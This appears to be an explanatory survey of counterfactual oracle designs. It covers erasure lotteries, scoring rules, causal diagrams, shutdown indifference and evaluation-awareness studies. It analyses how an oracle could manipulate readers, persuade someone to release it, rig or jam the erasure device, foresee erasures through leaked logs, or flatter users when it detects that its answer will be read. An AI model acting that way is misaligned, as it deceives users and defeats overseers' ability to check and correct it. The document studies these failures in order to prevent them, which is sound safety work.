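| Only the current episode counts | Later episodes add nothing to the reward | Using read answers to make later questions easier |

To give Alice the forecast she wants, the erasure should also be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. If the device erases answers mainly during power cuts, then $\mathbb{E}[X\mid E]$ is a forecast for days with power cuts, even though no answer influences the lottery.

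One variant in the 2015 post has this difficulty. For designs that score a reader's reaction, Armstrong suggested isolating the first reader and having the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb would go off before the reader could speak to anyone else. A commenter pointed out that some answers depend on how likely a nuclear explosion is. Random erasure avoids the problem because it changes almost nothing except whether Alice gets an answer.

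### The oracle does not need a false belief

Some readers of the 2015 post thought the trick depended on deceiving the oracle. One worried that a false belief would make it less accurate on other subjects. Another asked why a system convinced that nobody was listening would answer at all.

A counterfactual oracle can know the whole design, including the 99% chance that Alice will read its answer. It gets no reward when she does, so it prepares its answer for the 1% of episodes in which the answer is erased, even though it doesn't expect an erasure. The scorer rewards accurate answers in those episodes, which gives the oracle a reason to answer.

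A counterfactual oracle's answer can differ from its belief. Suppose Alice asks, "Will anyone read this answer?" The oracle assigns a 99% probability to someone reading it. But it is rewarded only if the answer is erased unread, so the forecast with the highest reward is 0%. Every answer from such an oracle is implicitly conditional on nobody reading it, and a reader who forgets this will misunderstand the answer. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that this condition is false as soon as someone reads the answer, so the forecast describes the wrong world.

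Armstrong also put the idea into the reward because he thought a self-improving system was much more likely to keep its original values than to keep a false belief or an odd way of making decisions. Nobody has tested this on a self-improving system. The argument against deceiving the oracle is stronger, because an oracle that already knows the truth about its readers cannot discover it later and change its behaviour.

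### The same result as a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* offers a way to check the design without calculating any rewards. A causal influence diagram has nodes for the system's decision, its reward and the relevant parts of the world, with arrows showing what affects what. The system can influence a part of the world if a chain of arrows leads there from its decision, and it may have an incentive to do so if a chain also leads from there to its reward.

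An ordinary question-answering system has both chains:

$$\text{answer}\rightarrow\text{world state}\rightarrow\text{reward}.$$

A second arrow runs directly from the answer to the reward, because the scorer compares the answer with the world. That arrow is harmless because it represents the reward for accuracy, while the chain through the world state represents the reward for making the world fit the answer.

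The designers remove that chain by tossing a biased coin after Alice submits her question. In "read mode" Alice reads the answer and the reward is always 0, which cuts the arrows into the reward. In "reward mode" nobody reads the answer, which cuts the arrow from the answer to the world. This version's scorer gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the oracle does best by naming the single most likely answer instead of an average.

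Everitt and colleagues represent both cases in one diagram called a twin network. It contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The copies share background causes, such as the demand for a company's products.

| Diagram | Can the answer affect this world? | Does this world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | Yes | Yes |
| Coin toss, read mode | Yes | No |
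| Coin toss, reward mode | No | Yes |
| Twin network, actual world | Yes | No |
| Twin network, counterfactual world | No | Yes |

Only the ordinary system has "yes" in both columns. Alice can learn something about one copy from a forecast for the other because the two share causes. In the company example, profit in both worlds depends on the same undisturbed figure of 6.

The twin network rewards the oracle for its accuracy about a world that usually doesn't exist, so no scorer could observe it. The coin toss solves this problem by occasionally making that world real. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* instead moves the erasure into the world model the oracle plans with. This gives the oracle the right goal without anyone having to erase real answers, but its answers can only be as good as the model's predictions of what happens when nobody reads them.

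The diagrams are a check on the design's logic, but they can't establish that a real device lacks the causal links they leave out, because the person who draws them decides which arrows to omit. The method also assumes a perfectly rational system that considers only what its answer causes. An oracle that treated its own answer as evidence of what its copies were answering could find connections that the arrows don't show. Such diagrams are also poorly suited to a structure that depends on an earlier event, which is why the coin toss needs a separate diagram for each mode.

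### Erasure as a way to choose training data

In machine learning, a system improves by comparing its outputs with known answers, called labels. An erasure can then mean that the designers have selected the current episode for training.

Christiano's version began with human supervision. *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment, far too fast for a person to approve each decision. Whenever the machine needs approval, it tosses a coin with about a 0.001% chance of heads. If the coin lands heads, the machine consults a person, who can take hours to reply. In every case, the machine predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads and acts on that prediction.

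Christiano points out that this is an ordinary conditional prediction as long as the machine cannot foresee the coin, even though it sounds like a question about an imaginary world. Like the erasure device, the coin makes the hypothetical situation happen on rare occasions, which the designers can observe and use for training.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares this with the usual practice of labelling some data, training a system and then deploying it. That practice can fail because the world changes after training, or because the system learned a pattern that held only in the training data. He therefore recommends labelling a random sample of the cases that arise in use, and training on them continuously. The system answers each case before a random draw decides whether the case counts as training data. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't perform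 well only in the cases that count.

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* combines Armstrong's design with Christiano's random selection. Wei Dai adds that the oracle's answer must not influence whoever or whatever produces the label. People may look at the question, but the answer has to stay in a protected system until the label is ready. A simple program then measures the distance between the answer and the label. The oracle keeps learning after deployment so that it can adapt when the world changes, although it may perform very badly while it adjusts.

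Bengio and colleagues use a similar separation in their recent design for a predictor. Its training never uses the effects of deployed predictions to choose between models.

Christiano says the random draw formally guarantees that training cases do not differ noticeably from other cases. For an oracle, this guarantee applies to the questions and answers but not to the outcomes. A forecast of 6 is exactly right if the device erases it and 1.8 too low if people read it. Good performance in erased episodes therefore shows that the oracle forecasts well when nobody reads its forecasts, but it is weak evidence of how accurate its published forecasts will be.

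A random sample is also better at measuring average performance than at finding rare disasters. If one answer in 10,000 were disastrous, a sample of 500 erased episodes would contain no such answer about 95% of the time. Even if the sample did contain one, the scorer would measure only its distance from the truth, and the answer would cause no observable harm because no one reads an erased message.

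The design can also work without rewards. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) replies to Christiano's question about whether a plain sequence predictor, which forecasts the next observation in a series, would be enough. After an erasure, the designers add a special marker to the series. The predictor always forecasts as if the marker had just appeared, so its forecast is the best guess for an unread episode, as before. Comparing this with a forecast made without the marker gives a rough measure of how much influence a published answer would have. For the company, an ideal predictor would give 6 with the marker and 10.5 without it, so Alice would see that readers have a large effect on the outcome.

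### What training on rare erasures costs

At a 1% erasure rate, the oracle gets one training episode per 100 questions on average, so 500 episodes take about 50,000 questions. This total typically varies by roughly 2,200 in either direction. At Christiano's rate of 0.001%, they would take about 50 million questions. Each label also has to wait until the outcome is known, which takes a year for a question about next year's profit.

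Erasing more answers speeds up training. At a 10% rate, the 500 training episodes take about 5,000 questions. Alice still loses 500 answers, but she reads 4,500 answers from an oracle that is still learning, instead of 49,500. It would therefore make sense to erase every answer at first and lower the rate as the oracle improves.

Designers can also reduce the number of erasures needed by training the oracle on past data before anybody uses it and keeping the random erasures for later corrections. They can put many questions into one episode and add up the scores, so that a single erasure provides many labels. Christiano expects a sophisticated system to need very few direct observations, since it can learn from other sources about the people it has to predict. The oracle would still learn slowly about rare kinds of events, because even many erasures might include hardly any relevant cases.

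### Whether zero reward misleads the learner

Michaël Trazzi, a commenter on Armstrong's work, objected that the reward scheme could prevent the oracle from ever learning the right thing. The derivation describes an oracle that already knows how to maximise its reward. A real one has to learn from a record of questions, answers and rewards, and 99% of those rewards are zeros unrelated to the quality of the answer. Trazzi argued that these zeros could mislead the oracle.

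With squared error, for example, the highest possible score is 0. An absurd forecast of 25 gets 0 if people read it, while a good forecast of 7 for a company that turns out to earn 6 gets −1 if the device erases it. A learner that compared these two results would conclude that 25 was the better forecast. Over enough episodes, the better forecast scores higher on average because every forecast has the same chance of erasure, but the learner may need a very long record to learn this.

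How much harm the zeros do depends on the learning method. Many reinforcement-learning methods change a model in proportion to

$$(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(p),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi(p)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer $p$, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward so far. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi(p)$ points in the direction that makes the answer more likely. If the baseline is zero, a read episode with $r=0$ changes nothing. If the baseline is −1, every read episode makes the model slightly more likely to repeat whatever it happened to say. These changes cancel out on average, but there are 99 of them for each one that carries information.

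Another participant asked why the designers couldn't skip the learning step after a read episode. Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. Skipping doesn't change which forecast is best, because read episodes add zero to every forecast's expected reward. By Trazzi's account, Armstrong regarded a zero reward as equivalent to skipping, or at worst as slower. Armstrong was right about methods without a baseline, but Trazzi's concern applies to methods in which the zeros affect what the oracle learns. Since skipping has no downside, designers have little reason to risk training on the zeros.

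Trazzi also worried about early training, when the oracle's answers are still close to random. People read 99% of them, and one might by accident persuade somebody to release the system. The reply was that a random answer has a negligible chance of doing this, and nothing in the reward makes it more likely. This is convincing for an oracle that starts with random numbers or strings of letters, but less so for one built from a language model, whose first answers are already fluent and may reflect manipulative habits. Erasing all the early answers would stop people from reading the random messages, but a manipulative habit that did not reduce accuracy could survive training.

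### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme on their invented companies. The oracle was a multi-layer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. In each episode it forecast the profit of a randomly chosen company. The undisturbed profits ranged from 26 for the first company to 1 for the last. The network learned only from episodes in which its message was erased, as Trazzi's critic later suggested.

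The squared error fell to zero in erased episodes, but in read episodes it levelled off well above zero after an initial fall. Both results follow from the arithmetic. Let $\pi_0$ be a company's undisturbed profit and $p$ the forecast. An erased forecast is wrong by $\pi_0-p$. After a read forecast the company earns $0.7\pi_0+0.6p$, so the forecast is wrong by $0.7\pi_0-0.4p$.

| Forecast | Error if erased | Error if read |
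|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pi_0$ | $0.7\pi_0$ |
| Half the undisturbed profit | $0.5\pi_0$ | $0.5\pi_0$ |
| The undisturbed profit | 0 | $0.3\pi_0$ |

An untrained network that forecasts roughly zero does better when people read its forecasts, because readers' pessimism brings profits closer to the forecast. As training raises the forecasts, the error on erased forecasts falls faster than the error on read ones and drops below it halfway. By the end of training, every read forecast is too low by 30% of the profit the company would have made if nobody had read it. This leaves a mean squared error of about 21.5 across the 26 companies, which further training on erased episodes would not remove.

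In the earlier version of the paper, Armstrong drew each company's profit at random, with a standard deviation of 1, around an average that ranged from 23 down to −2 across companies. No forecast could anticipate the random part, so even a perfect oracle would have had an average squared error of 1 in erased episodes. The later version gave each company a fixed profit, so this error could reach zero.

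The experiment confirms, as expected, that a network trained on outcomes that follow unread messages learns to forecast those outcomes. The network had to learn only 26 numbers, and a table of each company's profit after an erasure would have produced the same result. If the designers had instead trained the network on outcomes that follow read messages, its forecasts would have drifted towards the self-fulfilling values, again without any attempt to influence readers.

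The network had no information about readers or the erasure device, and it could not plan. It therefore could not have manipulated anyone under any reward scheme, so its good behaviour is not evidence of whether this scheme would restrain an oracle that could. A more informative test would need a system able to find manipulative answers, such as a language model writing forecasts for simulated investors. Researchers could train one copy on episodes where its forecast is read and another on episodes where it is erased, and compare how often each copy chose an answer for its effect on the investors.

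## When the answer affects the chance of being read

The case for a counterfactual oracle assumes that messages are erased at random, regardless of the answer. An ordinary safety filter could break that assumption. Suppose the filter withholds alarming messages from Alice, and the scorer treats withheld messages as erased. The oracle can then raise its chance of a reward by sounding alarming, even if this makes its forecast less accurate.

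Let $e(p)$ be the probability of erasure after a forecast $p$, and let $s(p)$ be the expected score of that forecast after an erasure. The expected reward is now

$$P(E\mid p)\,\mathbb{E}[S(X,p)\mid E,p]=e(p)\,s(p).$$

A proper scoring rule makes $s(p)$ highest at the honest forecast, but it has no effect on $e(p)$. An oracle that maximises the product will give up some accuracy whenever doing so changes the chance of erasure enough to increase the product.

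### Why the sign of the score matters

Suppose the company in the example now earns 4 or 8 with equal probability if nobody reads a forecast. Its expected profit is still 6, and the variance is 4. An erased forecast of $p$ then has an expected score of $12p-p^2$ under the product score, $2pX-p^2$, and $-4-(6-p)^2$ under squared error. Suppose also that the oracle has found one forecast that makes erasure much more likely and another that always reaches readers.

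| Forecast | Chance of erasure | Expected reward, product score | Expected reward, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 1% | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 50% | 13.5 | −6.5 |
| 25 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under the product score, a forecast of 3 earns less than the honest one in any given erasure, 27 against 36. But it gets erased 50 times as often, so its expected reward is 37.5 times as high. Under squared error, scores are never above zero, so erasure can only lower the oracle's reward. Even an honest forecast loses 0.04 on average because of unpredictable luck. The absurd forecast of 25 loses nothing because it is never scored.

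The two rules favour the same answer when erasure is independent of the forecast, but they push the oracle in opposite directions when erasure depends on it. At the honest forecast $m$ the slope of $s$ is zero, so the slope of the expected reward is $e'(m)\,s(m)$. The oracle therefore gains by shifting its forecast towards more erasure if $s(m)$ is positive, and towards less if it is negative.

Even a weak influence on the chance of erasure can shift the best forecast. Suppose each one-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points, from 1% at a forecast of 6 to 1.1% at 7. The best forecast under the product score is then about 7.47. Under squared error it is about 5.79, provided that the scorer rejects negative forecasts.

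Designers might hope to solve this by choosing a better reward for read answers than zero. If a read answer earns a constant $c$, the expected reward becomes

$$e(p)\,s(p)+\big(1-e(p)\big)\,c=c+e(p)\,\big(s(p)-c\big).$$

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does can change its probability. They prove a result implying that the choice of $c$ makes no difference when erasure is unriggable. When the oracle can rig erasure, it seeks readers if the honest score is below $c$ and avoids them if it is above. Under squared error, setting $c=-4$ means no forecast beats the honest one, but a forecast of 25 that is sure to be read ties with it. This setting also requires the designers to know the variance of every outcome they ask about. If the variance were 9 instead of 4, the oracle would again gain by reaching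 readers.

The same paper gives an example of an agent exploiting an event it can rig. A robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people who look old enough to drink. It later earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Staff check 1% of attendees, and the robot loses 1 if they find it made a mistake. Half the attendees are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether someone is an adult two times out of three. The robot gives wristbands to everybody because this has an expected reward of 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look old enough.

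When scores are positive, the AI has a stronger incentive to influence the chance of erasure if erasure is rare. In the discussion under *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong (2016) made it a condition that the probability of the erasure event stays unaffected. A commenter called gjm considered an AI that cares only about worlds in which some event did not happen, and wrote that if it saw even a tiny chance of influencing the event, it might be "extraordinarily keen to do so". Adding a tenth of a percentage point to a 1% chance of erasure raises the expected reward by 10%, but adding it to a one-in-a-million chance multiplies the expected reward by about 1,000. Designers who lower the erasure rate so that Alice can read more answers therefore also give the AI more reason to manipulate that rate.

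### When a person decides whether to read

Messages also go unread because people ignore them. Suppose the designers leave out the device and only record whether Alice opened the forecast. The oracle writes a one-line summary, which Alice reads to decide whether to open the rest. She opens 90% of forecasts with a plain summary but only 20% of those that look like routine notices.

If the oracle earns the product score only when Alice doesn't open the forecast, an honest forecast of 6 has an expected reward of 3.6 with the plain summary and 28.8 with the dull one. The dull summary doesn't make the forecast less accurate, because only the number is scored. Alice therefore receives excellent forecasts but rarely opens them.

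A fixed reward for each opened message has the opposite effect. The oracle gains by writing that the company may not survive the year, regardless of its actual forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke remark that news aggregators are already, in a sense, very weak manipulative oracles, because they deliver news that reinforces what the user already thinks. The incentive to be read seems more dangerous than the incentive to be ignored, since an oracle that seeks attention also gets more chances to influence people. An oracle that gains from being ignored is mainly a waste of money, although Alice still reads its summary.

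Both directions assume positive rewards. Suppose instead that the oracle gets a squared-error penalty when Alice ignores the forecast and zero when she opens it. It then avoids the penalty whenever she opens the forecast, so it writes the alarming summary after all.

Alice's choice of whether to read a forecast also distorts the question the oracle answers, much as erasures during power cuts would. If she ignores forecasts mostly in quiet years, the oracle's highest-scoring forecast describes quiet years.

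If the reward depends on a device's random draw instead of on whether Alice opens the forecast, an oracle that cannot affect the draw gains nothing by making its summary dull or alarming. When the device releases the forecast, the oracle gets zero reward whether or not she opens it.

### A draw that the oracle cannot reach

The most direct remedy is to make the random draw before the oracle receives the question and store the result where the oracle cannot see or change it. The device then follows the stored result without examining the message. This makes $e(p)$ the same for every forecast, so the honest forecast is again best under both scoring rules.

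The source of randomness matters too. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) preferred something like a quantum measurement to an event that is random only because the AI does not know the result, since the probability of a quantum outcome stays constant. His second choice was a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

Even if the random draw is sound, the oracle can influence its reward if its message can change what the scorer records. A long message might crash the device, or a strange one might prompt a technician to switch it off, and the scorer might then record an erasure. The filter for alarming messages creates the same problem, but the designers can keep it if the scorer ignores it. A message that the draw releases and the filter then blocks should earn zero.

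When an agent can rig an event, Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest basing its reward on what would have happened if it had followed some default policy. At the concert, the reward for serving a drink would depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. They prove that the agent cannot rig this substitute event. An oracle's default could be a blank answer, so its reward would depend on whether the device would have erased a blank answer.

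That works less well for oracles than for the robot. If the device would have erased a blank answer but released the real one, people have read the forecast, and the profit reflects their reaction to it. Scoring the forecast in those episodes would again reward self-fulfilling answers, so the designers still need a draw that actually controls the device.

### Dividing the reward by the chance of erasure

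Economists have studied a similar problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each option before a decision maker chooses one. Nobody finds out what the rejected options would have led to, so the market can only score forecasts about the chosen one, and experts can gain by influencing the choice.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes that the chance for solar is only 1/3. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast, and the company picks whichever option looks more profitable. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast has not improved. If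 the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company picks solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert's correction to the solar forecast has an expected reward of 2/9.

An earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solves this by having the decision maker choose at random, giving every option some chance, and dividing the score by the probability of the option chosen. An unlikely choice carries a proportionally larger reward, so each forecast counts the same on average however likely its option is. Suppose the company picks its favourite option 90% of the time. The honest expert expects to earn 2/9, or about 0.22. Lying about wind still earns 0.22 for the solar forecast but loses 0.32 for the wind forecast, so the expert does best by telling the truth.

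For an oracle, the scorer would pay $S(X,p)/e(p)$ after an erasure and nothing otherwise. The expected reward is then

$$e(p)\cdot\frac{s(p)}{e(p)}+\big(1-e(p)\big)\cdot 0=s(p).$$

The chance of erasure cancels out, and $s(p)$ is highest at the honest forecast. In the earlier table, the product score would now give 36 for the honest forecast and 27 for the forecast of 3, even though the device erases a forecast of 3 half the time.

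This remedy suits designers who deliberately erase some answers more often than others. They might erase half of all forecasts of 8 or more to get extra training data on extreme answers. Without the division, an oracle rewarded by the product score would raise its forecast from 6 to 8, because this raises its expected reward from 0.36 to 16. With the division, the expected reward is 36 for a forecast of 6 and 32 for a forecast of 8, so the oracle would keep its forecast at 6.

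Dividing the reward by the chance of erasure does much less against influence that the designers have not noticed. In a decision market, the decision maker sets the probability of choosing each option and so knows it exactly. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), which considers markets with several forecasters, adds that forecasters need not know these probabilities as long as they trust that every option has some chance. The oracle need not know its chance of erasure either, but the scorer must. If the scorer divides by 1% when a message has raised the chance to 50%, the oracle keeps the whole fiftyfold gain.

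Chen and colleagues also prove that no scoring scheme can guarantee strict honesty in such a market unless every option has a positive probability. The oracle has a similar problem when its message is certain to get through. The scorer never has an erased answer to score, so the oracle gets 0, which under squared error is better than the honest forecast's −4. Chen and colleagues show that even if every option's probability is positive, the market's worst possible loss has no limit when a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the resulting rewards as highly variable.

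If the device erases every forecast with the same 1% probability, dividing by that probability only multiplies every reward by 100. The company's honest forecast earns 3,600 in one episode out of 100 instead of 36, and the rewards are just as noisy relative to their average. The division causes serious difficulty when different answers have very different chances of erasure. Suppose a forecast of 25 has a one-in-a-million chance. Under squared error its expected reward is −365, far below the honest forecast's −4, but the oracle receives a loss of about 365 million once in a million episodes and zero otherwise. Over 50,000 episodes, the penalty has a 95% chance of never appearing. In that case, a system that learns from experience would receive only zeros for 25, but a loss of 400 each time the honest forecast was erased.

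Statisticians often cap such weights, but a cap restores the incentive. If the scorer never multiplies a score by more than 1,000, the forecast of 25 has an expected reward of about −0.37, which is higher than the honest forecast's. Dividing by the probability therefore works for an oracle that can calculate its expected reward correctly, but it may fail for one that has to learn it from experience.

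### Paying the same when people read the answer

The designers could instead leave the erased score alone and change what a read answer earns. If it earns the expected score that the same answer would get after an erasure, the expected reward is

$$e(p)\,s(p)+\big(1-e(p)\big)\,s(p)=s(p).$$

An honest forecast is then worth 36 under the product score and a forecast of 3 is worth 27, no matter how often the device erases either one. Rewards also vary much less than under division, because the oracle no longer depends on a rare, large reward.

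The idea comes from Armstrong's work on shutting AI systems down. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turned against people. The AI would normally try to take control of the explosives. Armstrong proposed changing its utility function so that it would not care whether they went off. Take two groups of possible worlds with the same history up to a random event, and let $U_1$ and $U_0$ be the AI's expected utility if the event does or does not happen. In worlds where it happens, the AI's utility changes from $u$ to

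$$u-U_1+U_0.$$

The average over those worlds is now $U_1-U_1+U_0=U_0$, the same as if the event had not happened. For an oracle, the event is the release of its answer. The oracle normally earns zero when its answer is read, so $U_1=0$ and the correction adds the expected score after an erasure.

This payment has to remove any incentive for the Oracle to make its message more or less likely to be read. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper that Armstrong wrote with Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, sets the same requirement for a shutdown button, which the agent should have no incentive to make people press or to stop them from pressing. In economics, Boutilier's compensation rules similarly offset an expert's personal interest in the decision that follows a forecast.

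Calculating the payment requires knowing the expected score of a forecast after an erasure. That score depends on what the company would earn if nobody read the forecast. This is what Alice is asking the oracle, so a designer who already knew it would not need the oracle.

One tempting shortcut is to take the forecast at its word. If a forecast of $p$ is honest, its expected product score is $p^2$, so the scorer could pay $p^2$ whenever people read it. With a 1% chance of erasure, the expected reward would be

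$$0.01\,(12p-p^2)+0.99\,p^2.$$

This is 36 for an honest forecast and 615.5 for a forecast of 25. The oracle would again give the highest forecast the designers allow, and it would gain from doing so even if it influenced no one.

Armstrong's version avoids the shortcut by using the AI's own probabilities and utilities, which assumes that designers can find and edit them. That is easier in a mathematical model of an agent than in a neural network. The method also fails if the AI becomes certain that the event will happen, as it would if an oracle found a message sure to reach readers, because calculating $U_0$ then means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out a further weakness in a related method, which gives an agent compensatory rewards when it switches from one goal to another. The agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting these rewards, so it has no reason to preserve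 them when it modifies itself.

More recently, Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests building the indifference into the agent's preferences by training it to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths, so it has no reason to resist or hasten a shutdown. An oracle trained this way would compare erased answers only with erased answers and ignore $e(p)$. The designers would not have to calculate a payment, but they would have to rely on training to produce these preferences.

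Neither division nor payment helps if the oracle can influence *when* erasures happen. Suppose the company is equally likely to win a contract and earn 8 or lose it and earn 4, and the news comes out on the morning of the forecast. If the oracle could make erasure depend on the news, it might arrange a 2% chance of erasure after a win and none after a loss. The overall chance is still 1%, so the scorer notices no change. But every erased episode now ends with a profit of 8, so a forecast of 8 gets a perfect score under squared error, whereas an honest forecast of 6 used to get −4. Alice then reads a forecast of 8 for a company whose expected profit is 6. The scorer could divide by the chance of erasure on each kind of morning, provided that this chance never fell to zero, but it would need to know in advance which news mattered.

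### Erasing the answer only in the oracle's model

Koen Holtman's design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* separates the world in which the oracle learns from an imaginary one in which it plans. In the planning world, people always see a blank screen, so there is no real lottery for the oracle to bias. The oracle predicts what happens next, compares each possible answer with that prediction, and chooses the answer with the highest expected score. It then shows this answer to people in the real world.

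The chance of erasure in the planning world is 1 for every answer, so the expected reward is $s(p)$. An answer that could jam a real erasure device earns no extra reward for that, because the planning calculation includes no such device. Holtman calls a planner indifferent to part of its planning world if replacing that part with anything else would leave its expected utility unchanged. Designers can check for indifference with a causal influence diagram. Holtman had earlier built another safe agent using balancing terms similar to Armstrong's. The planning version of that agent behaves identically, but Holtman considers its safety much easier to see from the diagram.

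The drawback is that the oracle never observes what it has to predict. If people read every real answer, the learning record contains no blank screens. Suppose the original company earns $4.2+0.6p$ after a forecast of $p$ and 6 without one. Even a perfect record of read forecasts would establish only the formula for profit after a forecast. A model that treated a blank screen as a forecast of zero would predict a profit of 4.2, and nothing in the record would contradict it. The oracle would then honestly announce 4.2, with no incentive to manipulate anyone, and be wrong whether or not the forecast was read.

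Holtman suggests learning from times when people received an answer to a different question, since that answer told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. In years when Alice asked about a different company, this one would have earned 6, so the model could learn the right number. The questions must be unrelated, because a forecast that a competitor will collapse could easily change the company's profit.

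Designers could also erase a few real answers at random and use them only to train the model. Biasing the lottery would then earn the oracle nothing in the current episode, because its reward comes entirely from the planning world. Designers would still need to protect the lottery, since a message that changed which answers the device erased could leave the model with a misleading sample.

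## Predictable erasure, leaks and tampering with the scorer

Even if no message can bias the lottery, the oracle may be able to predict the result. Suppose the device makes its draw at midnight and writes the result to a log file, and the oracle's input happens to include that file. Then in 99 episodes out of 100, the oracle knows before answering that Alice will read the forecast and that the forecast will earn no reward.

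### When the oracle can see the draw coming

The argument for honesty treated the chance of erasure as a positive constant. Let $z$ be everything the oracle observes before it answers. If the answer cannot affect the draw, the expected reward is

$$P(E\mid z)\,\mathbb{E}[S(X,p)\mid E,z].$$

When the log shows that Alice will read the answer, $P(E\mid z)$ is 0, so every answer has an expected reward of 0. An honest forecast of 6 earns the same as an absurd forecast of 25 or a message that persuades Alice to release the system. The reward neither encourages nor discourages manipulating her, so any other tendency the oracle has, even a weak one, can determine what it says.

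A perfect maximiser has a reason to forecast accurately even if it sees only a one-in-a-million chance that the log is wrong. It then does best by forecasting the profit in that unlikely case. Alice may want a different forecast, because whatever corrupted the log may also have affected the company.

Armstrong explains this danger by comparing the oracle to someone who is certain that President Kennedy was never assassinated. At first this person has to believe in a vast conspiracy to fake the evidence. After a thorough investigation, they may have to settle for a miracle. An oracle that answers as if nobody will read its message gets into a similar position when the evidence says that somebody will. Armstrong therefore wants the assumption of erasure to change the oracle's expectations about the future but not about the past. For any event $B$ before the draw, this means

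$$P(B\mid E)\approx P(B).$$

A truly random draw satisfies this condition. Armstrong warns that the design fails if the oracle can predict a process that its designers thought was unpredictable. For example, the device might erase answers whenever the wind at a weather station exceeds some speed at noon. An oracle that forecasts the weather well will know on most mornings that no such wind is coming. It then has to forecast profits for a day when a storm arrives against all the evidence. For a company that insures roofs, that forecast is a poor guide to profits on a day without a storm.

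Real systems learn from examples, so their behaviour also depends on which examples they have seen. One oracle might always forecast accurately, while another does so unless it can tell from the log that Alice will read the answer, in which case it flatters her. If the designers train only on erased episodes, both get exactly the same scores, so training doesn't favour the honest one. Always forecasting accurately is simpler, which is some reason to expect a network to learn it. But a language model that already tends to flatter people could keep doing so when its answers will be read, because it was never trained on those episodes.

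This is why Christiano, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, makes the draw after the system has answered and requires that the learner be unable to predict it. He doubts researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this, but thinks it is useful to check that a nearly perfect solution exists for extreme cases.

Designers can guard against both leaks and bias in the erasure lottery by combining an early draw with a late one. A number drawn before the question arrives might leak to the oracle, and the oracle's message might influence a number drawn after the answer. Designers therefore draw a whole number from 0 to 99 at each of these points and erase the answer if the two add up to 0 or 100, which happens 1% of the time. The oracle would have to predict a number that doesn't exist yet to foresee the erasure, and to bias it, the oracle would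 have to influence the late number and also know the early one.

Designers can also train a second model to look for cues they have overlooked. *Synthesizing training data* considers a system that trains each morning on data from earlier days and then works on the current day's data, which may be obviously new. It is unclear how the system will respond to inputs it can recognise as unlike its training data. The essay suggests training a "distinguisher" to tell training data from test data, so the system can stop or give a warning. For an oracle, the distinguisher would receive the same input as the oracle and guess whether the device will erase the answer. If it does better than chance, the input contains a cue. If it doesn't, there may still be a cue that only a more capable oracle could find.

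Holtman's design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids the problem of predictable erasure. The oracle always plans as if the screen will be blank, so there is no random draw for it to predict.

### Can models tell when they are being tested?

No published experiment in this area tests a counterfactual oracle, but researchers have measured whether language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions about whether the record came from a test. They chose the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well for one sometimes worked badly for another.

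The results are AUROC values, the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that larger models detect tests better.

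These scores depend partly on which real conversations the researchers used. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies in a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it looked. Every judge found conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. The researchers also asked the models directly, so the results measure whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it thinks about this unprompted or behaves differently as a result.

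A model may also recognise a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. They compared each model's activity on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activity gave them a direction inside the network, which they used to separate 100 real chat messages from 100 questions from an honesty test.

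At the best layer of each network, the AUROC was above 0.7. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from the honesty test three times each, a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. Real chats and honesty questions differ in style and subject, so some of the separation may reflect those differences instead of a concept of being tested. Still, an oracle may find a cue without mentioning it.

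Heidari and colleagues also compared successive training stages of two of the models. The distinction was already present after the initial training on text, became clearer after the models learned from example answers, and then stayed about the same. An oracle built from a language model might therefore have some ability to recognise tests before its designers train it on any erasures.

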